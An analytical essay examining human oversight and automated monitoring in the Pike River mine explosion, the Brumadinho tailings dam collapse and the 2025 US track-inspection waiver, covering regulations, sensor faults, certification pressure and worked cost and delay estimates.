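The mine's ventilation plan, signed in 2008, required a ventilation engineer to choose the sensor locations, set the alarm levels and review those levels every month. The company never appointed one full-time. Peter Whittall, the chief executive at the time of the explosion, said the role was part of the mine manager's job and that a consultant was on call to help. The consultant, John Rowland, said he would never have accepted those responsibilities, because he was not permanently at the mine. White described himself as the "de facto ventilation engineer". The plan gave the mine manager and the ventilation engineer more than 90 duties between them, and the commission concluded that White could not have carried them out while also running the site.

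Several people pointed out the gap. In June 2010 a deputy, Dene Murphy, wrote in capitals on an incident form, "Who is the mine ventilation engineer?" and threatened to contact the mines inspector. White signed off the form two weeks later, noting a discussion with Murphy and plans for permanent ventilation structures. The company later chose an employee to train as ventilation officer (the same job), but the training had not begun by November.

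New Zealand law did not require the post. Queensland and New South Wales had made it compulsory in 1999, after an inquiry into the 1994 disaster at Queensland's Moura No. 2 mine. A New Zealand committee reviewed that inquiry's recommendations in 1996 and decided against requiring the post, because only the country's largest coal company was big enough to need one.

Controllers in the surface control room saw the alarms first, but the company had not trained them in gas monitoring. They asked for training shortly before the explosion. A plan from December 2008 was supposed to set out their response at each trigger level, but it was not in use. It was also inconsistent, with three levels in one part and four in the part on methane. In October 2010 staff drafted a new procedure for methane alarms that depended on a ventilation officer, an underground text-messaging service and an alarm log book,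 none of which existed.

White relied on people to bring problems to him, and said he made himself available at the start of every shift. He told the commission he did not know that the sensor at the bottom of the shaft had been broken for eleven weeks. He had attended a meeting on 7 October that resolved to set up gas monitoring there. He read the deputies' reports only "on occasion", and accepted that a ventilation officer would certainly have looked at the information in them. According to Mining Monthly, the mining consultant David Reece told the inquiry that "simply reading" a deputy's report was enough to see that the mine was struggling with ventilation.

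Borichevsky did study the gas data, partly because New Zealand's emissions trading scheme required the company to account for its methane. He said he used to print the records, look for the cause of each spike and report to the morning production meeting, until Ellis took over the meetings and lost interest in the subject. Ellis denied this and said nothing had prevented Borichevsky from talking about gas levels. The commission did not settle who was right, but it found that the meetings had stopped discussing methane spikes by late 2010, just as the need to discuss them was growing.

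### What cheap analysis would have cured

Simple software could have found some of the measurement failures by comparing the two sensors in the shaft, flagging a reading that stayed flat for hours and listing overdue calibrations. Someone would still have had to repair the faults, and the controllers' screen already carried a permanent note that the sensor at the bottom of the shaft was "faulty" and "waiting for spare". Software also could not have analysed air that nobody measured. Reece estimated that Queensland's rules would typically have required seven fixed sensors beyond the shaft in a mine like Pike River, but Pike River had none there that reported to the surface.

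Automation would have helped more with the problem that no one was reading the reports. Today's software could turn 48 days of handwritten shift reports into a single chart in minutes and send it to the manager, the directors and the mines inspector. That would have made it much harder for managers to remain unaware of the gas readings. Yet the mine already owned a program that recorded alarms and required a response, and had not connected its most important sensor to it, so the price of analysis was not the obstacle. Unless someone was responsible for following them up, more alerts might only have added to the controllers' workload, a known problem in nuclear control rooms.

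Automated analysis would have done the least to overcome the unwillingness to stop work. The machine-mounted sensors already cut the power automatically at 1.25% methane, without anyone having to read them. Some miners covered the sensors with plastic bags, blew compressed air over them or overrode them with metal clips. One said he did it to avoid waiting for an electrician. A better detector would have cut the power just as often and given the miners the same reason to bypass it. Software could have reported each bypass to the surface, but the company's incident system already contained at least 14 such reports.

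People also ignored readings they had taken themselves. About two weeks before the explosion, a miner measured more than 5% methane and told a deputy, who answered, "We'll be right, just quickly get [the job] done." They kept working for at least ten minutes.

The net-value formula leaves out this problem because it counts a loss as prevented once the reader has found the hazard. In the invented starting case, a reader who caught half of the machine's misses was worth about £3.8m a year. If managers act on only one in ten of that reader's warnings, the loss prevented falls from £5m to £0.5m and the cost of needless stops from £1m to £0.1m. The review still costs £0.2m, so the reader's net value falls to about £0.2m. A more perceptive reader would add little if managers still acted on so few warnings.

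If a roof fall did push out the methane, even a perfect alarm would have come very late. Readings took up to 44 seconds to reach the control room, and the power took another 8 to 13 seconds to trip after a high reading. The readings were more useful in the weeks beforehand, as evidence that the mine was producing more gas than its ventilation could handle. Department of Labour investigators concluded that the mine should have been working one fewer place. That would have been expensive for a company that was behind schedule and trying to raise another $70m. Four days before the explosion, White told the board that gas was "more a nuisance and daily operational consideration than a significant problem".

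### New Zealand's new rules

The New Zealand Government replaced its mining rules with the *Health and Safety in Employment (Mining Operations and Quarrying Operations) Regulations 2013*, then replaced those with the *Health and Safety at Work (Mining Operations and Quarrying Operations) Regulations 2016*. As amended to July 2025, the 2016 regulations require an underground coal mine to have a site senior executive, a manager, a surveyor and, where it needs the corresponding control plans, electrical and mechanical superintendents. They also require two officials who are closer to the gas readings.

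The ventilation officer must hold a certificate of competence. If the ventilation proves inadequate or a barrier fails, workers must withdraw from the affected area, and the person responsible for that area must notify the ventilation officer. An underviewer, who is a certificated supervisor, must be present on every production shift. An underviewer who hears of a suspected methane hazard must inspect the place as soon as it is practicable and safe to do so.

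The regulations also require a third person, whose post they do not name, to be above ground whenever anyone is underground. This person must be trained to answer alarms, able to cut off the underground electricity and authorised to act in an emergency. Pike River's controllers lacked the training. Repeated methane spikes of 2% over a fortnight may not count as an emergency, so spotting that trend fits the ventilation officer's job better.

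The rules for instruments are also stricter. Each main return and each return from a separately ventilated section needs at least one methane monitor that sets off an alarm at the surface, and the mine must record every alarm. It must also record the date, time and place whenever high methane shuts down a machine. If the monitoring system fails, everyone in the mine must withdraw to a place of safety unless the mine has a procedure for using portable monitors and enough of them to monitor the affected area continuously. Pike River had broken sensors and too few hand-held detectors, so it would have struggled to meet that condition.

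At Pike River, work continued unless somebody decided to stop it. Under the last of these current regulations, losing the gas readings is itself a reason to stop, even if nobody has found any gas.

Under the American rule for atmospheric monitoring systems, 30 CFR 75.351, the surface operator passes alarms on to others, whereas New Zealand expects the equivalent operator to be able to cut the power personally. The American regulations specify more of the response in advance.

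| | New Zealand | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the surface | Trained to answer alarms, able to cut power, authorised to act in an emergency | Designated operator who identifies the sensor and notifies staff |
| Alarm level in the return | Set in the mine's own ventilation plan | Alert at 1.0%, alarm at 1.5% |
| Withdrawal of workers | At 2% | At 1.5% in the return, with few exceptions |
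| Power to a coal-cutting machine | Off to the cutters at 1.0% and to the whole machine at 1.25% | Off at 2.0% |
| Calibration of sensors | "Regular" | At least every 31 days |

The American calibration rule would clearly have improved on Pike River's haphazard maintenance. But it might not have exposed the fault in the sensor at the top of the shaft, since the calibration on 4 November also used gas of a known concentration. To find that fault, someone had to test the sensor near the top of its range.

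Enforcement may be a weakness. A company that fails to appoint a ventilation officer faces a fine of up to NZ$50,000, which is small compared with the cost of stopping production. An underground mine may not operate for more than 28 days without a surveyor unless the regulator allows it, but the regulation on ventilation officers contains no such limit.

There is little evidence that the new posts have changed practice. Reece told the commission that a ventilation engineer would be "constantly" looking into methane problems and would go underground every second or third day, but this describes how a good engineer does the job, not what happened after New Zealand made the post compulsory. At least one other New Zealand mine, Spring Creek, already had a ventilation officer in October 2010, so not every appointment is due to the law. Accident figures don't help much, because the country had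 only five underground coal mines in 2010 and disasters were already infrequent. The commission lists five underground disasters before Pike River, beginning in 1879, and the gaps between successive disasters, including Pike River, range from 17 to 43 years. Even a perfect record in the 13 years since the 2013 regulations would be too short to show that the officials were the reason for it.

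## Brumadinho: disputed pressure readings and the engineers who signed

Dam I, which held waste from the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed at about 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019. The mudflow killed 270 people and two unborn babies. The gas readings that no one acted on at Pike River were mostly real, but at Córrego do Feijão the mine's owner and its regulator disagreed about whether the most alarming pressure readings were real.

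Two pressure gauges in the dam reached emergency level fifteen days before the collapse, according to Brazil's National Mining Agency. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse. Interpreting the gauge readings meant telling a faulty instrument from a real change. Certifying the dam required a different judgment, about how close to collapse a dam can be when its readings are steady.

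### How a dam turns to liquid

Tailings are the wet, finely ground waste left after a plant extracts metal from ore, and a tailings dam holds them back. Under the upstream method, builders start with a small dam and raise it by placing each new bank on top of tailings already deposited behind the last one. This is cheaper than other methods but less stable, because the waste becomes part of the structure. Builders raised Dam I this way ten times between 1976 and 2013, to a height of 86 metres. The mine stopped adding tailings in July 2016.

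The simplest piezometer is an open pipe in a borehole with a screened opening near the bottom. Water enters the pipe and rises to a level that shows the pressure at that depth, and a technician lowers a meter into the pipe to measure the water level. Electronic versions measure the pressure directly and can send readings to a computer.

Water pressure matters because it pushes the grains apart and so reduces the friction that holds a slope together. For each unit of area:

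**strength = (pressure from the material above − water pressure) × friction coefficient**

At Dam I, 20 metres of the iron-rich tailings would press down with about 520 kilopascals (kPa). If the water pressure at that depth is 150 kPa and the friction coefficient is 0.7, the strength is about 260 kPa. If the load from gravity on the slope is 200 kPa, the factor of safety, which is the ratio of strength to load, is 1.3.

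Loose grains tend to pack closer together when they slide. If water fills the gaps and cannot escape in time, it takes over the load that the grains had carried, and its pressure jumps. If the pressure reaches 450 kPa in this example, the strength drops to about 50 kPa and the factor of safety to 0.25. The tailings then flow like a heavy liquid, which is called flow liquefaction. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) identified this as the way Dam I failed. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, commissioned the panel of four engineers through its lawyers. Videos show that the slope collapsed in less than ten seconds. About three-quarters of the stored tailings poured out in less than five minutes.

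### The readings of 10 January

Until September 2018, technicians read almost all of the dam's piezometers by hand, about once a month. According to the Expert Panel's *Historical Instrumentation Data* (2019), Vale put electronic sensors inside 49 of the existing open-pipe piezometers in August 2018 and collected data from 46 of them once a month until December. On 10 January 2019, a central system began receiving readings from each of the 46 every five minutes. By the time of the collapse, it could have gathered about 200,000 readings. Collecting that many from the same 46 instruments at the old monthly rate would have taken about 360 years.

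The two emergency readings date from the same day. MercoPress' *Brazil's mining giant Vale was aware of problems with tailings dam* (2019) reported that the mining agency had concluded that the rise in pressure compromised the dam's stability and that Vale had not told the agency about it. The agency said that with correct information it could have forced the company to take emergency measures that might have averted the disaster. Vale said a configuration error had caused the equipment to give false values.

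There was a configuration error. Each sensor sent its data to a small recorder on the dam, and a central device collected it from the recorders. Contractors had installed 50 recorders, but only 46 were registered in the central device. The mismatch assigned the wrong readings to 17 of the 46 automated piezometers. Investigators later matched 13 of them to the right data, but the January readings from the other four were lost. The Expert Panel's description of the error does not mention the agency's two emergency readings, so it does not establish that they were among the 17.

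Such an error is dangerous even when the alarm is false. In a hypothetical dam, gauge A is deep, normally reads 200 kPa and has a trigger level of 250 kPa. Gauge B is shallow, normally reads 80 kPa and has a trigger level of 100 kPa. If the system swaps their labels, B appears to be at twice its trigger level while A looks unusually safe. If the pressure at A then rises to 260 kPa, the system will report it as a reading from B, which everyone may have learned to ignore by then.

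A swap affects the readings from the moment somebody changes the equipment, and B's new readings match A's old ones. A real rise in pressure is more likely to develop over time and affect neighbouring gauges. Software can make these comparisons in seconds, but they only show which explanation is more likely. An independent measurement is a better test. Since the sensors at Dam I hung in open pipes, a technician could probably have checked both gauges by hand within a day.

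According to police records that Brazilian media published in February, employees of Vale, TÜV SÜD and a contractor were still exchanging emails on 23 January about the discrepant readings of 10 January and about five automated piezometers that were not working. Police asked a TÜV SÜD engineer what he would have done if his son had been working at the dam. He replied that, once someone had confirmed the readings, he would have told his son to leave and called Vale's emergency staff.

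That answer puts confirmation before evacuation, which is reasonable only if confirmation is quick. The mine's offices and canteen lay below the dam. Suppose evacuating everyone for two days while technicians checked the gauges would have cost £2m, and a collapse would kill 270 people, counting each death as a £2m loss. Evacuation is then worthwhile if the chance of a collapse in those two days is above roughly 0.4%. An engineer could therefore be almost certain that the equipment was at fault and still have good reason to move people first. New Zealand's rule on withdrawing miners when gas monitoring fails follows similar reasoning.

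### Did the instruments give warning?

Moving people in response to those readings might have saved them, but possibly by luck, because Robertson and colleagues found that none of the dam's monitoring devices had detected a precursor to the failure. The devices included piezometers, ground-based radar aimed at the face, survey markers along the crest, and inclinometers, which measure movement inside the dam. Water levels in the dam were generally steady or slowly falling. Drone video taken seven days before the collapse showed no signs of distress.

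This contradicts the mining agency's account of rising pressure. The panel had the advantage of correcting the swapped data, but it had no January readings from four of the instruments, and its connection to Vale is a reason for caution. Its explanation for the lack of warning is still physically plausible. Iron oxide had bonded the grains together, making the tailings stiff but brittle, so they barely moved before they lost their strength. Readings every five minutes were of little use because the collapse took ten seconds and most of the tailings left the dam in less than five minutes.

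The panel attributed the failure to creep (slow internal movement under a constant load) combined with a small loss of strength after heavy rain. It ruled out drilling on the dam that day as a cause because its computer simulations produced no collapse, even when the tailings around the borehole lost their strength. A 2021 study for Brazilian federal prosecutors by CIMNE, an engineering research centre in Barcelona, instead identified the drilling as a potential trigger. Neither explanation requires an earlier rise in pressure that the piezometers should have shown.

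Satellite data are the best evidence that someone could have predicted the collapse. The panel analysed the data afterwards and found that the face of the dam had been moving down by less than 36 mm a year, somewhat faster in the wet season. It considered this consistent with ordinary settlement. But Grebby, Sowter and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors to the Brumadinho Tailings Dam collapse*, found movement that settlement did not explain and concluded that the timing of the collapse would have been foreseeable.

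Their forecast relies on the fact that some slopes speed up as they approach failure, so one divided by the speed falls towards zero. If a slope moves 2 mm in one month and 4 mm in the next, this value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero a month later. But a dam that speeds up every wet season can produce a similar line and then slow down again. Researchers who already know the date of a collapse also know which acceleration to take seriously. To show that the method would have worked at the time, they would need to apply it to many dams, including ones that did not collapse, and count the false alarms.

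The record therefore does not show that a person or machine could have foreseen the collapse by reading the dam's own instruments better. In the net-value formula, the catch rate is zero for any hazard that leaves no trace in the evidence examined. Cheap satellite analysis might have provided such a trace, but so far the support for this comes from analysis done after the collapse.

There was much stronger evidence that the dam was weak. Its slope was steep and its drainage was poor. Water had periodically seeped from the face since the fourth raise in 1995, when the designers called the conditions "very unfavorable". The design documents for the sixth raise reported factors of safety lower than required. Ground tests before the collapse had provided detailed information about the loose, waterlogged tailings inside. In June 2018, drilling a drain caused a local loss of strength, and Vale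 installed no more drains of that kind. An engineer could have decided from this evidence that nobody should be working below the dam, even without being able to predict that it would fail on 25 January.

### The certificate

That kind of decision was part of TÜV SÜD's job. Mining companies in Brazil had to submit regular declarations of stability, and Vale hired and paid the firm that issued them.

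In May 2018, one of the firm's Brazilian engineers wrote to colleagues that Dam I would probably not reach a factor of safety of 1.3 in the liquefaction analysis. He added that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration, and that the mine would then have to stop. He expected Vale to ask whether they would sign anyway. Brazilian prosecutors later made the email public. The final analysis gave a factor of 1.09, and the firm signed the declaration.

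A slope with a factor of safety of 1.3 can lose 23% of its strength before the load exceeds what remains, while one with a factor of 1.09 can lose only 8%. The difference matters even more in a brittle material, because once part of the slope gives way, its strength drops sharply and the rest has to carry more of the load.

After the collapse, the same engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign or not. He said he understood this as pressure, with the contract at risk. He was under investigation at the time and had a reason to share the blame, but the email shows he had anticipated the question months before the collapse.

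TÜV SÜD has consistently said that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. That may be a good legal defence, since the mining agency made a safety factor of 1.3 the legal minimum for this kind of analysis only after the collapse. It is a weaker defence of the engineering judgment, because the firm's own engineer had been using that minimum.

If the prosecutors' account is right, the problem at this stage was a lack of independence. The engineers had done the analysis and knew what a low result meant. Better software might have given them a more precise factor of safety, but at 1.12 or 1.06 they would have faced the same choice between disappointing a client and signing. The certifier had formal authority to stop the mine, but the company paying for the certificate may have kept much of the real authority.

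### The court cases in late 2026

Nearly eight years after the collapse, no court has convicted anyone of a crime over it. Criminal proceedings against employees of both companies opened in Brazil on 23 February 2026 (ECCHR, *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*, 2026). ECCHR, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, is a campaign group that supports the victims' families. According to Agência Brasil (2026), the court will hear survivors, witnesses and defendants until May 2027, and the judge may then send the case to a jury. The original defendants were eleven former directors, managers and engineers of Vale and four employees of TÜV SÜD.

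In April 2026 the Superior Court of Justice revived the case against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's former chief executive, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence. That brought the number of accused to 16 (*Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO*). Prosecutors say Schvartsman knew of the risks and failed to act. In June the same court unanimously refused to end the proceedings against four other defendants (Carneiro, 2026, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*), one engineer from Vale and three from TÜV SÜD (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*).

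The main civil case against TÜV SÜD is in Munich, where about 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600m. The court has been taking evidence from two Brazilian engineers and a German one. It held hearings on 2 and 3 December, and another is due on 10 December. Knauth (2026) reported in *Unfall* that, according to the claimants' lawyer, Brazilian staff had doubts about the dam and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and the decision to certify it followed immediately. The first Brazilian witness testified that people saw the German engineer as a kind of superior.

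His standing matters because the court must decide whether the German parent company is responsible for what its subsidiary did. The news agency KNA (2026) reported in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* that the technical experts' opinions had still not arrived in late November. Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They have not decided whether to bring charges, and ECCHR warns that the time limit expires in January 2029.

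A Brazilian court established Vale's own civil liability much sooner. In July 2019 it ordered the company to pay for all the damage but did not set an amount. Disputes about the payments continue. *Fachin suspende decisão do STJ e libera benefício a vítimas de Brumadinho* (Mendes, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the president of Brazil's Supreme Court allowed new emergency aid to go to people affected by the collapse, while Vale was still contesting an order to fund it.

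A signature was supposed to make clear who would answer for the dam, but courts in two countries are still deciding whether responsibility lies with the engineers who signed, the managers who wanted the certificate or the companies that employed them. If it falls mainly on the engineers, they may come to resemble a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for people who are blamed when a system they had limited control over fails.

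### Who reads the data under the tailings standard

The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020) was the mining industry's main international response to Brumadinho. The United Nations Environment Programme, the industry's International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), and an investor network called Principles for Responsible Investment convened the review that produced it. The standard is voluntary unless a government adopts it, but ICMM's members have committed to following it. It divides responsibility for a dam among several people.

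| Role | Main duty | Position | Part in reading monitoring data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Executive | Answers for the safety of the company's tailings facilities | Reports to the chief executive and communicates with the board | No routine part, but must have scheduled communication with the Engineer of Record |
| Responsible Tailings Facility Engineer | Answers for the integrity of a particular facility | Appointed by the company for that site | Reviews and approves technical monitoring reports |
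| Engineer of Record | Confirms that the facility's design and construction are sound and meet the applicable rules | Usually an outside firm represented by a named senior engineer, but can be an employee | Recommends how often to analyse data, reviews departures from expected behaviour, approves reports |
| Independent reviewers | Examine the design, the risks and the way the company manages them | Outside the team that designs and runs the facility | Review the dam's performance periodically |

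The Accountable Executive may delegate tasks but not accountability. The operating company must analyse the monitoring data, but the standard does not specify which employee does it. If the dam departs from its expected behaviour, the company must promptly send the evidence to the Engineer of Record and follow a plan that sets out what to do at each trigger level. The Responsible Tailings Facility Engineer and the Engineer of Record must both approve the technical monitoring reports, so at least two named people answer for the interpretation.

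Under these rules, someone would have had to send the 10 January readings to the Engineer of Record and start the planned response, even if everyone suspected a configuration error. A good plan would include a hand measurement and a deadline for it. The standard does not require people to leave during the check, so evacuation would depend on the company's plan.

The standard relies much less on people reading the data when a dam is brittle. Engineers often manage uncertain ground by building, measuring how it behaves and adapting the design. The standard endorses this method for failures that develop gradually, but for brittle failures it requires conservative design, regardless of what might trigger them. Under that rule, it would not matter whether creep or drilling set off the collapse of Dam I. The engineers would have to assume that something could trigger a loss of strength, and design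 the dam to withstand it.

The standard also tries to protect the independence of the people who sign. The Accountable Executive must choose the Engineer of Record, and the purchasing department may advise but not decide. Facilities whose failure would do the most harm need an independent safety review at least every five years, and the same contractor may not carry out two in a row. Independent reviewers must certify in writing that they follow good practice for avoiding conflicts of interest. Companies must have a confidential procedure for employees and contractors to raise concerns, and may not retaliate against anyone who does.

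The mining company still pays all of these people, directly or through a firm it has hired. But an engineer who refuses to sign can now appeal to an executive, and a review board may agree with the engineer. That makes it harder for a manager to get a signature by quietly pressuring one engineer. These protections would help less at a company whose senior executives also wanted the mine to stay open.

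### Software beside the engineers

Brazil's mining agency responded to the collapse by requiring continuous automated monitoring at the dams whose failure could cause the most damage. Vale now runs monitoring centres around the clock. Large mining companies elsewhere also use automatic piezometers, radar and satellite measurements, with software that combines the results and flags unusual values. The tailings standard still requires the two engineers to approve the reports, however much of the analysis the software does.

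A common way to automate the analysis is to train a model on past data to predict each gauge's reading from recent rainfall and earlier pressures. The software then raises an alert when a reading is too far from the prediction. If the gauges at Dam I had normally distributed errors and the software flagged anything more than three standard deviations from its prediction, chance alone would put 0.27% of readings outside the limit. With 46 gauges reporting every five minutes, there would be about 36 false alerts a day. Most of them could be removed by requiring several unusual readings in a row, which would delay real alerts, or unusual values at neighbouring gauges, which could miss a local problem.

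Such a system would probably have exposed the swapped labels on the first day, because readings from 17 gauges would have differed from their predicted values at once. It would have been much less likely to detect that the dam was close to failure, because Dam I had been in a poor state for years and a model trained on its records would have learned to treat that state as normal. Software can compare a dam's present behaviour with its past, but somebody still has to judge whether the past behaviour was safe. That takes knowledge of how the dam was built and how its tailings behave when they slide, most of which is not in the piezometer data.

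The Engineer of Record is most valuable for this part of the work, and mining companies have had difficulty finding enough people to do it. The job requires long experience with similar dams, and the standard increased demand for such people much faster than universities and firms could train them. After Brumadinho, mining companies disclosed 1,743 tailings facilities to investors, and there are many others. If one engineer could properly look after five facilities, the disclosed ones alone would need about 350 Engineers of Record. They would also need independent reviewers with comparable experience, who could not review their own work.

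Software can let the same number of engineers cover more dams. Suppose an engineer who looks after five facilities spends half the working week analysing data, and software cuts that time by 80%. Each facility then takes 60% of the time it did before, so the engineer could look after eight. Alternatively, the engineer could keep the same five and spend the time saved visiting the dams and questioning the assumptions behind their designs. As with the examiner in the O-ring example, the effect on safety depends on which the employer chooses. Catalini, Hui and Wu's "Missing Junior Loop" may also apply, because plotting and questioning instrument data is one way junior engineers learn how a dam behaves.

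The prosecutions may worsen the shortage by showing engineers that signing for a dam might lead to years in court. The shortage does make it easier for an engineer with other clients waiting to refuse to sign, but the company may then look for someone less experienced who will.

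## American railways: trading visual inspections for automated measurement

The tailings standard kept the engineers' role, but American railway regulation now lets automated measurement replace some human inspections. Since spring 2026, a railroad that measures its track automatically at least once a month may have a person inspect it once a week instead of twice. This differs from replacing one of two radiologists who read the same mammogram, because the machine measures the track's shape while the person looks at its parts.

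### What each can find

Federal rules require a qualified inspector to look over busy main lines twice a week, with at least one day in between. The inspector walks the track or drives along it in a hi-rail vehicle, a truck with extra wheels for running on rails. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), twelve senators who opposed the change listed 17 kinds of problem that inspectors look for besides faults in the track's shape, including broken crossties (the beams under the rails), missing spikes and obstructions.

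An automated track geometry system uses optical and inertial sensors on a railcar or locomotive. It measures gauge (the distance between the rails), how level the two rails are with each other, and how far they deviate from a smooth line. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) gives the system's tolerance for gauge as 0.04 inches. A person with good hand tools would probably be accurate to an eighth of an inch, and a person in a moving truck sees only the larger deviations. The system also measures the track under the weight of a train, as McBeth (2021) pointed out on behalf of BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads.

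The system cannot directly detect bad drainage, rotten crossties, cracked joint bars (the plates that bolt two rails together) or faults in switches. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, argues that this matters less than it seems, because if those components stop working, the track geometry will change and the system will detect the change (The Hill, *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*).

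That argument is good for crossties, which rot over several years, but poor for a joint bar that holds the rails in place until the day it breaks, or a flood that washes out the stones under the track between two runs. The machine also measures only the track it travels on. A CSX inspector told the World Socialist Web Site, an outlet hostile to the railroads, that dispatchers keep sending the measuring trains down the same tracks and that two tracks in the inspector's territory never get one (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026).

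The best direct comparison of the two methods is the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017). Researchers ran two field tests, each with four participants per method, on track that included deteriorated spots. Overall, geometry systems and inspectors in hi-rail vehicles were equally good at telling bad track from sound track. Inspectors did better on the broad category of track needing maintenance, while the machines did better on safety-critical geometry. Both tended to report no defect and missed many defects. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between the methods, but it gives little support to the idea that either makes the other unnecessary.

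### From a coal line to a national waiver

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began testing a trade-off between visual and automated inspections in 2018. Its *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program To Evaluate Automated Track Inspection* (2018) covered about 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and neighbouring states, mostly carrying coal. For 60 days BNSF kept its normal visual inspections and ran a geometry car about once a week. It then cut visual inspections of the main line to once a week for 60 days, and to twice a month for the rest of the year. In each phase BNSF had to keep serious defects below a target, which fell from 6.95 to 4.6 per 100 miles. If it missed a target, it had to revise the test. The agency's *Program Modification Approval* (2020) approved a fifth phase, which allowed up to four weeks between automated runs.

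Five other large railroads ran similar tests. By late 2021 nobody had reported a derailment caused by track geometry on any of the test territories, and BNSF's defect rate had improved. The FRA also noted that BNSF's inspectors were finding a consistent number of defects, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If inspectors make half as many visits and find the same number of defects, they are finding twice as many per visit, as one would expect if defects were going undetected for longer.

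The tests were also poorly designed to isolate the effect of fewer visual inspections. BNSF changed the frequency of human and automated inspections at the same time, and compared the results mainly with its own past. Several railroads never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections. The FRA analysed the data in 2023 and concluded that automated measurement had potential safety benefits. This finding supports adding automated measurement, but is much weaker evidence for reducing visual inspections.

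In 2021 the FRA let BNSF extend the arrangement to its route between Chicago and Los Angeles, but in 2022 it refused to add the route to Seattle while an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was studying the matter. BNSF sued and won twice. The committee closed its work in March 2024 without agreeing on anything.

In the second ruling, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) agreed with the agency that the choice was between automation with full visual inspections and automation with fewer, since railroads may use automated inspection as much as they like. But the FRA had asked BNSF to show that a wider waiver would improve safety, when the law requires only that it be "consistent with railroad safety". The court ordered the expansion because the agency had ignored its own earlier findings and, in the majority's view, had promised to expand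 the waiver if it went well. The third judge thought it had made no such promise. The court did not compare the two options using evidence of its own, so the ruling is weak support for the claim that fewer visual inspections are safe.

### Where the 4.54 comes from

Supporters of automation often cite BNSF's figures that inspectors find 0.01 defects per 100 miles and automated systems find 4.54. In the first ruling, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) attributed the figures to "observation by BNSF" and described them as manual inspection against automated inspection. According to The Hill, they cover two years, and the 4.54 is what automation and reduced visual inspections found together on the test territory. Under either description, the figures don't compare automation plus two visual inspections a week with automation plus fewer.

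BNSF's figures also appear to count only geometry defects, the subject of its argument when it cited them. A rate of 0.01 per 100 miles is one defect in 10,000 miles. CSX's inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles in April 2026, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), published by the track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED). That is about 44 defects in 10,000 miles, and none of them concerned geometry. BNSF's figures therefore show that automated geometry measurement finds more geometry defects than visual inspection from a truck, which few people doubt.

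The ratio has changed as people have repeated it. BNSF's numbers work out to 454 to one, but Smith also wrote that the FRA had found a ratio of 200 to one. A column in The Washington Times (2023) gave the inspectors' rate as 0.1, which makes the ratio 45 to one. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, says automation found more than ten times as many defects in some pilot programmes.

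### What the railroads asked for and what they got

In April 2025 the AAR requested a waiver for all its members. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request in a decision letter dated 5 December.

| | The railroads asked for | The FRA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to protect an ordinary geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours after notification |
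| Time to protect a severe one | 48 hours | At once on notification |
| If defect rates exceed the limit | Normal inspections return after two months | Normal inspections return the next week |

Protecting a defect means repairing it, slowing trains or taking the track out of service. A defect is severe if the rules would allow it only on track at least two speed classes lower.

The agency chose weekly visual inspections because that was the most common frequency in the tests, and it wanted to see them work widely before considering fewer. The Long Island Rail Road has already operated for decades under a waiver that allows weekly visual inspections with a geometry run every three months.

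For a defect that only a person can see, the cost of the change is a longer wait. If such defects appear at random times and the inspector has the same chance of noticing one on every visit, then:

**average wait = time between visits × (1 ÷ chance of noticing it − ½)**

| Visual inspections | Average wait if the inspector always notices | If the inspector notices half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.75 days | 5.25 days |
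| Once a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month | 7.6 days | 22.8 days |

On a line with 30 trains a day, about 105 trains now pass over a cracked joint that any inspector would notice before somebody finds it, up from about 52. The 2017 field study found that inspectors miss many defects, so the longer waits in the last column may be more accurate.

Automated measurement can also be slow to find defects. With one run a month, a geometry defect goes undetected for about 15 days on average, even if the machine never misses one. Much of the benefit therefore depends on railroads testing more often than the minimum. CSX's automated runs in April covered 26,730 miles. If they were all on the 4,516 miles of track it planned to include in the waiver, each stretch was measured about six times and the average wait was two and a half days.

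### The person who validates the data

The waiver removes some human work but also adds some. A person trained and qualified by the railroad must review and validate all the geometry data. Any exception (a reading outside the legal limits) counts as a defect unless that person finds it erroneous. An erroneous reading can occur at a frog, where one rail crosses another, because a gap in the metal can look like a sudden jump in gauge. Someone must then verify every defect in the field and report the measurement.

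Treating exceptions as defects by default protects nobody until a reviewer has looked at them. An inspector who finds a defect on the spot has to act immediately, but for automated measurements the 24-hour limit starts at "notification", which the FRA defines as the moment a qualified person has reviewed and validated the data. The railroad must do this promptly, but the letter sets no deadline. Suppose a railcar records an ordinary defect at 6 p.m. on Friday and the reviewer validates it at 9 a.m. on Monday. The railroad has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to protect it, 87 hours after the reading. Even a severe defect would go unprotected until the review, 63 hours after the reading. The FRA might call a weekend's delay unreasonable, but a railroad could not be sure of that from the letter.

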